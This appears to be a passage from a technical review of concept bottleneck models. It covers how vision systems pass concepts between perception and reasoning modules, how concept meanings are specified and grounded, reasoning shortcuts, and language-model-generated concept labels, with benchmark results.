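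| 1 | cylinder | blue | large | metal | −1.8 |
| 2 | cube | red | small | rubber | 0.9 |
| 3 | sphere | green | small | metal | 1.5 |
| 4 | cylinder | blue | small | rubber | 2.4 |

The reasoner never receives the image. It checks whether the table satisfies the rule

$$\exists i,j:\ \text{shape}(i, \text{cylinder}) \land \text{color}(i, \text{blue}) \land \text{color}(j, \text{red}) \land x_i < x_j.$$

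A person can follow the answer from the picture onwards:

1. The perception module divides the scene into objects. A person can check that there is one row per object, and that no slot has merged two objects or missed one.
2. It assigns attributes to each object. She can compare every row with the picture.
3. The reasoner selects the blue cylinders, objects 1 and 4, and then the red objects, which is only object 2.
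4. It compares positions. Object 1 is to the left of object 2, since −1.8 is less than 0.9, but object 4 is not.
5. One pair satisfies the rule, so the answer is "yes".

Now suppose the lighting is poor and the perception module gives object 2 a probability of 0.48 for brown and 0.45 for red. The table lists it as brown, the search for red objects finds nothing, and the answer becomes "no". A person reading the table can spot the error, change "brown" to "red" and get the right answer. However, she can't see from the table that the decision was close, which is a drawback of passing hard values instead of probabilities. She also can't see why the module gave brown the higher probability.

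In *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (August 2026), Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel try to build such tables from very few labels. Their perception module uses slot attention and reserves a separate block of dimensions in each slot for each attribute. A penalty discourages correlations between blocks, so that the "shape" block does not also encode colour. The module also learns to reconstruct the image, which lets it train on unlabelled scenes. During training, it moves dimensions from attributes it predicts well to those it predicts badly.

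Mean attribute accuracy was 77.1% with features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, and labels for 1% of CLEVR (700 images), but colour accuracy was only 36.7%. With 15% of the labels, mean accuracy rose to 93.8% and colour accuracy to 84.6%.

Tiwari and colleagues then passed the tables to several reasoners and tested them on five rules, including the one about the blue cylinder. On average, a system that learns logical rules by gradient descent scored 93.9% with 1% of the labels and 96.9% with 15%. Decision trees scored about 68% in both cases, so the choice of reasoner mattered far more than the number of labels.

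The logical reasoner did surprisingly well with colours that were mostly wrong, since three of the five rules mention colour. This may be because some rules have the same answer for most scenes. For example, one rule requires a large red metal cube, which is one of 96 possible kinds of object. A random scene with six or seven objects contains one about 7% of the time, so always answering "no" would score about 93% on that rule unless the test scenes were balanced.

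A harder test, CLEVR-Hans3, has misleading correlations in its training scenes but not in its test scenes. An end-to-end network scored 100% in training and 70.3% in the test. With 5% of the labels, the two-stage system scored 97.0% in the test, which is strong evidence for separating perception from reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues also claim robustness with 1% of the labels, but the system then scored 71.2% in the test, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. The gap between its training and test scores was small mainly because training accuracy was also poor. When they replaced DINOv2 with an ordinary convolutional network, the system scored only 72.5% even with 15% of the labels, so the method depends heavily on good pretrained features.

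### Programs and text between modules

An object table has fixed columns, so it can't be used to answer a question about something it leaves out. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which instead chooses its intermediate values separately for each question. The language model GPT-3 reads the question and some example programs, and writes a short program without seeing the image. An interpreter runs the program line by line. Each line calls one of 20 modules, such as an object detector or a cropping function, and stores the result in a named variable that later lines can use.

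For instance, to find out whether a small truck is to the left or right of people wearing helmets, VisProg locates the people, crops the image to one side of them, and checks for a small truck in the crop. A person can inspect the box around the people, the crop and the answer. But a single line of the program can call an entire question-answering network, which is as opaque as any encoder.

VisProg answered 50.5% of a sample of compositional questions correctly, compared with 47.8% for the question-answering network alone. On statements about pairs of images it scored 62.4%, below the 76.3% of a network trained for that task. The intermediate results were useful for finding faults. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 examples per task and found that wrong programs caused errors in 16% of the compositional questions. In a task where VisProg had to find and name people or objects, letting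 users see the intermediate results and reword their instructions raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 63.7% to 75.7%.

*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes code of this kind as an interpretable and verifiable intermediate representation, but someone still has to verify it. VisProg writes a new program for each instruction, whereas *VisualCoding* (2026) refines one program for a family of tasks by running it on labeled examples, and then freezes it. A reviewer could therefore read the frozen program once instead of checking a new one for every question.

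The form of a message can matter even when the same tool produces it. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) gave multimodal language models the output of vision tools either as an image or as structured text. Each text entry has an identifier, a location, a reading and sometimes a label, and the text for a depth map also includes relations such as "patch A is in front of patch B". For the larger models, text improved average accuracy by about 19 points over the raw tool output. On questions about relative depth, GPT-5 Mini scored 52.4% with no tool and 81.5% with text.

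Some of this gain probably comes from work done before the text reaches the model. In a jigsaw task, for example, the text version includes scores for how well each candidate piece matches the surrounding edges, so the model has little to do except compare scores. Moving reasoning into the message makes the head's job easier, but people then have to trust whatever computed the message.

### Do networks have interfaces of their own?

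All these designs impose a boundary, but the online essay *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues that trained networks already contain boundaries and that researchers should look for them first. Its example is a customer who orders sculptures from an artist, where each order has to identify one sculpture. If there are only a few sculptures, the two can number them, as long as "1" always means the same sculpture. If there are very many, it is easier to describe parts, such as the number of figures and the expression on each face, and those descriptions also need stable meanings. The essay concludes that any two specialised modules that work together will settle on a consistent message format.

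If so, interfaces have two advantages over other parts of a network. Someone who works out an interface's format can read every message that uses it, without having to interpret each feature separately. Edits should also have fewer side effects, because the receiving module already responds consistently to what crosses the interface.

The argument depends on networks having separate modules, and one reader of the essay doubts that they do. His example is a function in the MySQL database that has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. It works well after 20 years of optimisation, but he sees no clear boundaries in it, because the easiest fix is usually to reuse whatever variable is at hand. He expects a neural network to do the same wherever its connections allow. Another reader replies that the function's comments divide it into five phases, and that each condition uses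 only a few variables. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) likewise describes the representations in large transformers as entangled, and recommends building modules with well-defined interfaces instead.

The disagreement matters less to someone who designs the boundary, but both sides have practical consequences. If networks use every connection available, the interface has to cut every connection that bypasses the concept layer. Many vision networks, including ResNet and DenseNet, have connections that skip layers, and just one that bypasses the concept layer gives the head a side channel, meaning unnamed values alongside the concepts. If modules do settle on consistent formats, these may not be the ones the designer named. An encoder and a head trained together can use small differences in the "red wing" score, say between 0.91 and 0.94, as a stable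 code for the species.

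## Specifying what each concept means

If an encoder can use small differences in the "red wing" score to encode the species, the score's name does not determine what the score means. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on CBMs and distinguishes concept semantics, which is the choice of concepts and what each one means, from concept grounding, which is how the model detects them in images. The papers mostly leave both implicit. A designer has to settle the semantics before she can judge the grounding, and she also needs a standard for judging it.

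Researchers use at least five such standards, and a faulty detector illustrates how they differ. Suppose the "octagonal" module for the German traffic signs has learned to detect the word "stop" regardless of the sign's shape. We will call this module the word reader.

### Labels, information and image regions

The most common standard is that the value predicts the human label. A score means "octagonal" if it is high for images that annotators labelled octagonal and low for the rest. This is measured by accuracy on new images, which falls if the module misses octagons at dusk. But a module that reads the word "STOP" instead of detecting the shape also meets this standard, because the labels for the word and the shape are identical in the German data.

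A score can also predict its label well and still carry a lot of other information. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) describe an encoder trained on pictures of simple white shapes, with full labels for shape and size. A classifier using the shape and size scores can predict better than chance whether each figure is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner, even though neither concept involves position.

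*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a stricter standard, under which a representation $z_j$ should carry all the information in its concept $c_j$ and only that information. The "only" part means that

$$I(z_j; x \mid c_j) = 0,$$

so for someone who already knows the concept's true value, the representation reveals nothing more about the image. Ordinary concept training rewards only the "all" part, but some newer objectives also penalise the excess.

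The shape and size scores fail this standard, but the word reader can pass it, since its output can match the label exactly. A module that reports 0 for octagons and 1 for everything else can also pass, because both codes carry the same information. The standard also excludes some scores that people might want. If snow lowers a stop sign's octagonal score from 0.96 to 0.70, the score carries information about the snow. A probability that accurately reflects uncertainty therefore can't fully meet the "only" requirement when some images are clearer than others.

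Another approach is to require that a concept's value depend only on the right part of the image, so that repainting anything else leaves the value unchanged. A bird encoder that recognises the species from the head and fills in the usual wing colour would fail. The word reader would pass again, because the word is on the octagonal plate. Marconato, Passerini and Teso illustrate this problem with a photograph of a red sports car. A map of the most influential pixels may cover the car without showing whether the model responded to "car", "red" or "sporty". Some concepts also have no region of their own. For instance, whether an ultrasound view is symmetric depends on most of the image.

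### Changing the concept in the world

The easiest way to expose the word reader is to change the sign. One could put a different word on an octagonal plate, as in Quebec, where stop signs say "arrêt", or print "stop" on a round one. Marconato, Passerini and Teso base their definition of meaning on changes like these. They assume that factors in the world, $G_1, \dots, G_n$, produce the image, and that the encoder turns the image into values $M_1, \dots, M_k$. A value is aligned with a factor if

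$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j\big),$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out the factor that belongs to value $j$ and $N_j$ is independent noise. There are two conditions:

1. As long as the value's own factor stays fixed, $M_j$ does not change even when someone forcibly changes the other factors.
2. As the factor increases, the average of $M_j$ either always rises or always falls.

One can picture a person turning knobs, one for each factor, and watching the encoder's values. If the "shape" knob changes one value, no other knob changes that value, and she can predict the direction of the change, she can safely name the value "shape". Marconato, Passerini and Teso call this name transfer.

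The word "forcibly" matters because shape and wording always change together in the German photographs, so observation alone can't separate them. Changing only the wording changes the word reader's output, so the word reader fails condition 1. Condition 2 excludes values that depend on a single factor in a scrambled way, such as a "size" score that jumps up and down as an object grows. Marconato, Passerini and Teso also prove that aligned values have no leakage.

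An aligned encoder can still have faults. A score that always falls satisfies condition 2, so an inverted "octagonal" score passes. The designer therefore has to specify the direction. An encoder can also be aligned on familiar images but fail on others. In the example of the white shapes, every training picture had the shape in the centre, and position leaked into the scores once the shapes moved towards the edges.

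Changing one concept sometimes changes another. Heating metal changes its colour, so a person who changes the temperature expects the colour value to change too. Marconato, Passerini and Teso allow for this by requiring each value to follow its own factor, even when another factor causes that factor to change. In practice, experimenters cannot change the wing colour of a wild bird. They have to edit photographs or look for natural exceptions, and an edit may change more than they intended.

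The remaining standard is that the head should produce the same output a person would reach by reading the concept values and working out what follows from them. Knab and colleagues mention a similar formal account of interpretability, which Barbiero and colleagues (2025) call inference equivariance. The three-sign head fails this standard because it still outputs "stop" when someone sets the red score to 0. However, a head can meet the standard even if the values it receives have the wrong names.

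### Reasoning shortcuts

Suppose a car follows the fixed rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and its encoder learns only from labels for the correct action. An encoder that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa will still get every action right. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut: the model predicts accurately and complies with its rules but grounds the concepts incorrectly. This causes harm when the rules change. If engineers reuse the encoder in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will mistake pedestrians in the road for red lights and drive on.

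Shortcuts are mainly a danger for interfaces with few or no concept labels. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) formally links them to the optima of the loss function. A model with a shortcut may already have reached an optimum, so better optimisation will not remove the shortcut.

The smallest example uses XOR, which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The encoder has to read two bits from an image, the head computes their XOR, and the training data contain only the final label.

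| True bits | Correct label | Inverted bits | Label from inverted bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The last column matches the second in every row, because $(1-c_1) \oplus (1-c_2) = c_1 \oplus c_2$. An encoder that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 therefore has the same loss as a correct one on every image, so more data of this kind will not distinguish them.

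There are other shortcuts too. An encoder that processes both bits together can map each of the four true pairs to any of four predicted pairs, which gives $4^4 = 256$ mappings. To keep the labels right, it has to map (0,0) and (1,1) each to either of those same two pairs, and (0,1) and (1,0) each to either of the other two. That leaves $2^4 = 16$ mappings, and 15 of them are wrong. If the encoder processes each bit separately, only the correct mapping and the inversion remain.

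The traffic-sign head has a milder form of the same problem. If the only training labels are the three classes, the encoder has to get "octagonal" and "has digits" right on those signs. But the head doesn't use "red", so that position could hold anything, including whether the photograph was taken at night.

### When output labels are enough

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues count the shortcuts in a task with the formula

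$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\} - 1,$$

where $g$ is a vector of true concept values, $\alpha$ is a mapping from true to predicted values that the encoder could learn, and $\beta^*$ is the correct head. The final 1 is the correct mapping. A designer can reduce the count in four ways.

One way to specify what each concept means is to choose a more informative output. The label $2c_1 + c_2$ has a different value for each pair of bits $(c_1, c_2)$, so there are no shortcuts, whereas the label "$c_1$ or $c_2$" is the same for three of the pairs, so the encoder can confuse those three without getting the label wrong.

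Another approach is to collect more combinations of concepts. An encoder that learns to read handwritten digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 determines the value of 5, adding 5 + 3 = 8 then determines 3, and the original sums determine 4 and 2.

Training the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts can also help, because the model then can't give two different digits the same value. Reconstruction doesn't prevent inverted bits, since a decoder can learn to draw a 0 whenever it receives a 1. Finally, the designer can restrict what the encoder can learn. For example, reading the bits separately cut the number of shortcuts from 15 to one.

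A zero count is not quite enough to guarantee correct concepts. The identifiability theorem that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues proved in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) also requires the following, in the version for a fixed head:

- The true concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the label.
- Each image determines its concept values, and each set of values determines one label.
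- When the encoder divides its probability between two sets of concept values with different labels, the head is less confident than it would be with the better of the two alone.

Under these conditions, any model that fits unlimited data as well as possible has the right concepts. Real photographs often break the second condition. For example, a photograph of a snow-covered sign may not determine the sign's concept values. The guarantee also covers only the combinations of concepts in the training data. The word reader is correct on every German sign and would be wrong only on signs outside the data.

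Marconato, Morettin and colleagues review a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that bounds concept error for finite data. It applies when a model uses the same function on each of $k$ similar parts of the input, such as $k$ digits, and when repeating a value $k$ times gives a different label for each value. As the label error $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the concept error is at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/k}$. With two digits, the bound for a label error of 1% is a constant times 10%, so concepts may be much less accurate than outputs. The result doesn't cover XOR, because (0,0) and (1,1) have the same label.

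A model that also has to learn the head can go wrong in more ways. Bortolotti and colleagues consider a model that predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training data contains even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs. The model can get all of these right by mapping even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, then subtracting the second value from the first. It then fails on a pair such as 2 and 3, where the difference is −1. In their experiments, shortcuts severely affected concept-based models, and combinations of the usual remedies often failed.

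Their definition of success is also weaker than a designer might expect, because it lets the model reorder or invert the concepts as long as the head reverses the change. By this definition, the inverted XOR encoder has learned the right concepts. That is reasonable if somebody will name the concepts later, but an interface on which 1 must mean "octagonal" needs some labels to fix the names and directions.

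Specifying what each concept means may not take many labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes methods that tie each concept to one labelled example, which provably reduces shortcuts if the concepts are separable enough. In the XOR task, one labelled image of a 1 rules out swapping 0 and 1 when the encoder reads the bits separately. When it reads them together, one labelled (0,0) pair still leaves eight mappings, seven of them wrong. Labels are therefore more useful when the architecture already prevents the encoder from mixing concepts. A procedure from Takemura and colleagues (2026; also reviewed by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues) checks before training whether a task's constraints allow only the intended mapping.

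### Complete and incomplete concept sets

A designer can specify every concept perfectly and still have too few for the set to be complete. Knab and colleagues write completeness as $y \perp x \mid c$, meaning that the image adds no information about the label once the concepts are known.

The three concepts in the traffic-sign example are complete for the three original signs. We could add a yield sign, which is red but not octagonal and has no digits.

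| Class | Octagonal | Red | Has digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No entry | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yield | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With four equally common classes, $H(Y) = \log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The vectors (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) each occur a quarter of the time and identify the sign. The vector (0,1,0) occurs half the time and leaves two equally likely signs, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Therefore

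$$H(Y \mid C) = \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.5 \text{ bits},$$

and the concepts provide only 1.5 of the 2 bits. A head that receives the true concepts has to give the same answer for "no entry" and "yield", so it is right on at most half of those images. Its accuracy can't exceed $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 75\%$, however complex it is.

If a model with these three concepts scores well above 75% on a large balanced test set, the extra information must come from leakage or a side channel. A perfect score would require at least 0.5 bits of extra information. The encoder might leak it by, for example, giving "no entry" an octagonal score of 0.02 and "yield" a score of 0.05. Adding the concept "triangular" removes the need for extra information because every sign then has its own vector.

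An incomplete concept set is harder to notice when the classes are unbalanced. If 45% of the signs are "no entry", 5% are "yield", and both classes have the vector (0,1,0), a head that always predicts "no entry" for that vector can be right 95% of the time overall while misclassifying every yield sign. Checking which classes share a vector, as well as the average accuracy, would reveal this.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that real concept sets are usually incomplete. Adding concepts helps, but it also gives people more to read. Knab and colleagues describe balancing a sufficient set against a manageable one as an open problem.

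### Vague, graded and disputed concepts

A concept may have no true value when annotators disagree about it, as when one calls a belly red and another calls it rufous. A score of 0.5 for "red belly" might mean that half the belly is red, that the photograph is too dark to tell, or that half of all annotators would say "red". These cases call for different corrections, and a better photograph would resolve only the second.

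Graded concepts are the easiest to specify. Knee joint narrowing, for example, comes in degrees, so the interface can pass a number on a defined scale. The causal standard applies without change: the score should rise as the joint space narrows and stay the same when anything else changes.

Vague concepts have clear cases but no sharp boundary. *Visual Knowledge in the Big Model Era* (2024) describes a theory in which a visual concept is defined by a prototype and a scope. For the concept of an apple, the prototype captures what is typical and the scope determines how much an apple can vary. A classifier that picks the nearest prototype has no scope, and tolerates variation within a category less well. A traffic-sign classifier of this kind would also assign a photograph of a dog to whichever sign looked most like it. A definition of a vague concept should therefore include examples near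 the boundary as well as typical ones.

Disputes can also come from differences between people. Marconato, Passerini and Teso argue that a concept is interpretable only to a particular observer. A doctor may need an explanation to include "intraepithelial", a term that would mean nothing to a patient, and a colour-blind person can't check some colour concepts at all. Labels from an existing dataset might use a familiar name in an unfamiliar sense. If two groups of annotators define a concept differently, a majority vote keeps the larger group's definition, and the smaller group will misread the concept's name. Splitting the concept in two, or saying whose definition applies, avoids this.

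### Grounding a name in example images

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, put the examples into the model itself. Their model first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair or the nose in a portrait, and masks everything else. It then compares each part with a set of learned prototypes. The probability of choosing prototype $j$ for part $i$ is

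$$q(S_i = j \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, e_j))}{\sum_{l} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, e_l))},$$

where $z_i$ is a vector computed from the part and $e_j$ is the vector for the prototype. Each prototype has a picture and a list of concepts, and the part takes its concepts from the prototypes it resembles. The head receives only yes/no values.

A table listing each prototype with its picture and concepts then defines how the model uses each concept. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", an image part counts as red if it looks like either one. A person can check the table for pictures that don't match their concepts. To make the pictures trustworthy, Colamonaco and colleagues compute each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can't contain anything the picture lacks. Halfway through training, they also replace each prototype with the most similar real image part.

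The method loses little accuracy. On CUB, it predicted 63.4% of species correctly, compared with 63.6% for an ordinary CBM, and concept accuracy was about the same. On photographs of celebrities, concept accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.5% and task accuracy from 84.0% to 83.0%. The table also helped correct errors. After training on coloured digits with deliberately noisy labels, correcting the concepts of the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

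A picture doesn't fully define a concept. A prototype showing a stop sign has both the shape and the word, and a person can't tell which one makes other images "similar", because a neural network computes the similarity. On CUB, Colamonaco and colleagues used the whole image as a single part, so a prototype for "red wing" shows an entire bird. Masking guarantees that the model doesn't use the hidden pixels when it compares a part with the prototypes, but the network that draws the mask sees the whole image, so those pixels could still influence the mask. More prototypes improve accuracy but give people more to check.

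Examples work best alongside a definition that says which property counts, and with contrasting cases that separate it from whatever usually accompanies it.

### A written specification

A specification for "octagonal" could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Octagonal |
| Definition | The plate of the traffic sign has eight straight sides of about equal length. |
| Value type | Yes or no. The score is the probability that the plate is octagonal, given the image, and 1 always means octagonal. Annotators may also answer "cannot tell"; training ignores those answers. |
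| Admissible evidence | The edges and corners of the plate. The wording, colour and location of the sign do not count. |
| Borderline cases | Bent or slightly rounded corners: yes. A plate seen at a steep angle: yes, even if its outline in the photograph is distorted. Snow on the upper corners: yes, if the lower corners show the shape. Outline completely hidden: cannot tell, even if the word "stop" is legible. |
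| Exclusions | A round plate with the word "stop": no. An octagon printed on a rectangular plate: no. Octagonal objects that are not traffic signs: do not label. |

Before anyone labels the full dataset, two people can separately apply the specification to the same hundred photographs. Where they disagree, the designer can add a borderline case or change the definition. The test set should include the round plate with the word "stop" and a blank octagonal plate, even if someone has to make them, because the word reader gets both wrong.

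## Choosing the concepts and getting labels for them

The specification for "octagonal" defines what an annotator should mark, but someone still has to choose which concepts to specify and then mark them in thousands of images. Knab and colleagues list the sources of concepts and labels for each CBM in their survey. None of the ten works from 2020 to 2022 uses a language model for either. Since 2023, many designers have used a language model to write the list of concepts and a vision-language model (VLM) to supply the labels, since a VLM can score how well a phrase fits an image.

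The methods below all start from names. Others find patterns inside a trained network first and name them afterwards.

### Expert lists and human labels

With an expert list, specialists choose the terms and annotators mark whether each one is present in each image. Annotators can follow a written definition, whereas a VLM may not. The drawback is the amount of work, since fully labelling CUB takes about 3.7 million yes/no judgements, one for each of 312 attributes in every photograph.

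Labelling concepts once per class takes far less work than labelling them in every image. Heidemann and colleagues' table for the German traffic signs needed only 1,849 entries. A class table works for traffic signs because signs of the same class share their features. Every stop sign, for example, has eight sides. But birds of one species can differ by sex and age, and a branch may hide the belly, so a class table will be wrong for many bird photographs.

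Koh and colleagues' majority vote turned CUB's image labels into such a table, with one row per species. The vote removes random mistakes. Each species has about 59 photographs, so if annotators independently erred a fifth of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong about an attribute that all birds of the species share. But the vote also lets an encoder get every label right by recognising the species, and more photographs won't fix this, because every photograph of a species gets the same labels.

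A designer who can't afford full image labels could keep the class table, ask annotators which body parts are visible in each photograph, and ignore the labels for hidden parts.

### Letting a language model write the list

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the experts and the annotators. For each class, they asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. Each prompt included two worked examples to set the format. They ran each prompt twice and combined the answers, because GPT-3's output varies.

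Five filters then shorten the list. Some use CLIP, a VLM that turns images and phrases into vectors that are similar when the phrase fits the image. In one run on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the filters reduced 177 concepts to 142.

| Filter | Removes a concept if | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" | 174 |
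| Class names | its text similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | "a cat", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Duplicates | its text similarity to another concept is above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Presence | its five best CLIP matches in the training images average below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Learnability | the trained neuron follows the CLIP scores too loosely (similarity below 0.45) | "a wheel", "a bed" | 142 |

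The class-name filter prevents explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat". In a model without any filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". That model was slightly more accurate than the filtered one (86.56% compared with 86.26%), so a designer who looked only at accuracy would see no reason to filter.

The presence filter is meant to remove concepts that don't occur in the training data, but legs do occur in CIFAR-10, which has many pictures of horses, dogs and deer. They are probably too hard for CLIP to make out in such small pictures. The filter actually tests whether CLIP responds to the phrase. That is worth testing when CLIP supplies the labels, but it can remove concepts that a person would find useful.

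### From similarity matrix to concept layer

For $N$ training images and $M$ concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues compute an $N \times M$ matrix

$$P_{ij} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j),$$

where $E_I(x_i)$ is CLIP's vector for image $i$ and $E_T(t_j)$ is its vector for the phrase that names concept $j$. Column $j$ shows how well each image fits the phrase. It takes the place of the 0s and 1s that an annotator would have written.

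They then add a linear layer on top of an existing network, with one neuron for each concept. Let $q_j$ be the outputs of neuron $j$ on all the training images. Training makes these outputs follow column $j$ by maximising

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_j, q_j) = \frac{\bar{q}_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_{:,j}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_j^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{P}_{:,j}^{\,3} \rVert}.$$

The bar means the values are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each entry is cubed separately. Cubing gives the best matches the most influence. An image two standard deviations above the mean enters as 8, and an image one standard deviation above it enters as 1. Finally, a sparse linear head learns to predict the classes from the concept scores.

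After rescaling, a score of 0 means the neuron responds to the image about as strongly as it does to the average training image, so the scores are not probabilities. In a training set of birds, an image with an ordinary beak would score near 0 for "beak".

The process took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single graphics card. Most of that time went to computing features and CLIP scores for every image. A model with 4,505 concepts classified 71.95% of ImageNet correctly, compared with 76.13% for the original network. On CUB, the figures were 74.31% and 76.70%.

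Oikarinen and colleagues warn that GPT-3 may leave out important concepts and that the method works best where CLIP works well. They recommend using existing concept labels for medical data that has them. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar method to chest X-rays without concept labels. GPT-4o lists the concepts, and CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, scores each X-ray for each concept. An algorithm then splits each concept's scores into two clusters, which become the yes/no labels. It will find two clusters in any set of scores, so even a concept that CXR-CLIP can't recognise will get some positive labels.

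LaBo ("Language in a Bottle"), a 2023 method by Yang and colleagues, uses CLIP's scores directly as concept scores. According to *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024), it shortens the language model's list by submodular optimisation, a way of choosing a subset when each addition is worth less the more the subset already covers. The list can still be long, with at least 2,000 concepts for CUB according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025). LaBo has no concept layer to train, but it has to run CLIP on every new image, and any error in CLIP's scores passes directly to the head.

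### Requiring a box for each concept

CLIP compares a phrase with the whole image, so a high score doesn't show where the concept is, or whether it is there at all. Srivastava and colleagues' own method, VLG-CBM, requires an object detector to find it:

1. A language model writes a list of concepts for each class, as in Label-Free CBM.
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any phrase, receives each training image with the concepts for that image's class. It returns boxes, each with a concept and a confidence.
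3. The method discards boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less. A concept counts as present in an image if it still has a box there.
4. Concepts without a box in any image leave the list.
5. The concept layer learns to predict these yes/no labels. Some of its training images are crops of a single box, labelled with only that box's concept.

The crops are meant to teach the layer to look at the right part of the image, but they also add some false negatives. A crop of a yellow head may well include a black beak, but the crop's label for the beak is still 0.

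To compare methods, Srivastava and colleagues limited the head to an average of five concepts per class. The "random" row gives results for a concept layer with untrained weights.

| Concept layer | CIFAR-10, CLIP features | CUB, CLIP features | ImageNet, CLIP features | CUB, features trained on CUB | ImageNet, features trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.55% | 25.37% | 18.04% | 68.91% | 41.49% |
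| Label-Free CBM | 84.05% | 31.35% | 52.88% | 53.51% | 60.30% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 41.97% | 24.27% | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 60.38% | 59.74% | 75.79% | 73.15% |

VLG-CBM did best in every column, and its lead was largest on birds. But with features from a network that had already learned the bird species, random concepts beat Label-Free CBM by 15 points, so accuracy in that column is weak evidence of the quality of the concept labels. The results with CLIP features are better evidence, because random concepts did badly there.

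Srivastava and colleagues also compared the detector's labels with CUB's. Precision, the share of the detector's positive labels that were correct, was about 72%. Recall, the share of CUB's positive labels that the detector found, was 97%. When they raised the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20, recall fell from 99% to 87%, but precision stayed almost the same. The detector's confidence therefore barely distinguished right boxes from wrong ones, and a stricter threshold would mostly discard correct labels.

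### How good VLM labels are

Published lists differ so much that it's hard to tell whether a model does badly because of its concepts or because of its labels. Debole and colleagues removed this difference by giving every model the same expert list. They used three datasets:

- Shapes3D consists of computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to say whether the scene contains a red pill.
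- CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and the task is to predict gender from 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses" and "mustache".
- CUB has its usual 200 species and 112 concepts.

The automatic labels came from LLaVA-Phi3, a small multimodal language model that answered a yes/no question about each concept. These labels were first compared with the human ones.

| Precision / recall | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
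|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst on Shapes3D, whose concepts are simple colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that its artificial scenes look too unlike the photographs the VLMs were trained on. If so, a designer can't predict a labeller's accuracy from how simple the concepts are, and has to test it on her own images.

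Grounding DINO's precision on CUB is 97% here but 72% in Srivastava and colleagues' check. The two groups may have compared its detections with different versions of the labels. If the detector is given only the concepts on a species' list, every detection will match labels copied from that list, even if it is wrong about what a particular photograph shows.

Debole and colleagues then trained models on the labels. Each cell below shows the F1 score on the task, followed by the concept AUC, which is the probability that a concept scores higher in an image that has it than in one that doesn't.

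| Task F1 / concept AUC | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CBM with LLaVA-Phi3 labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-Free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
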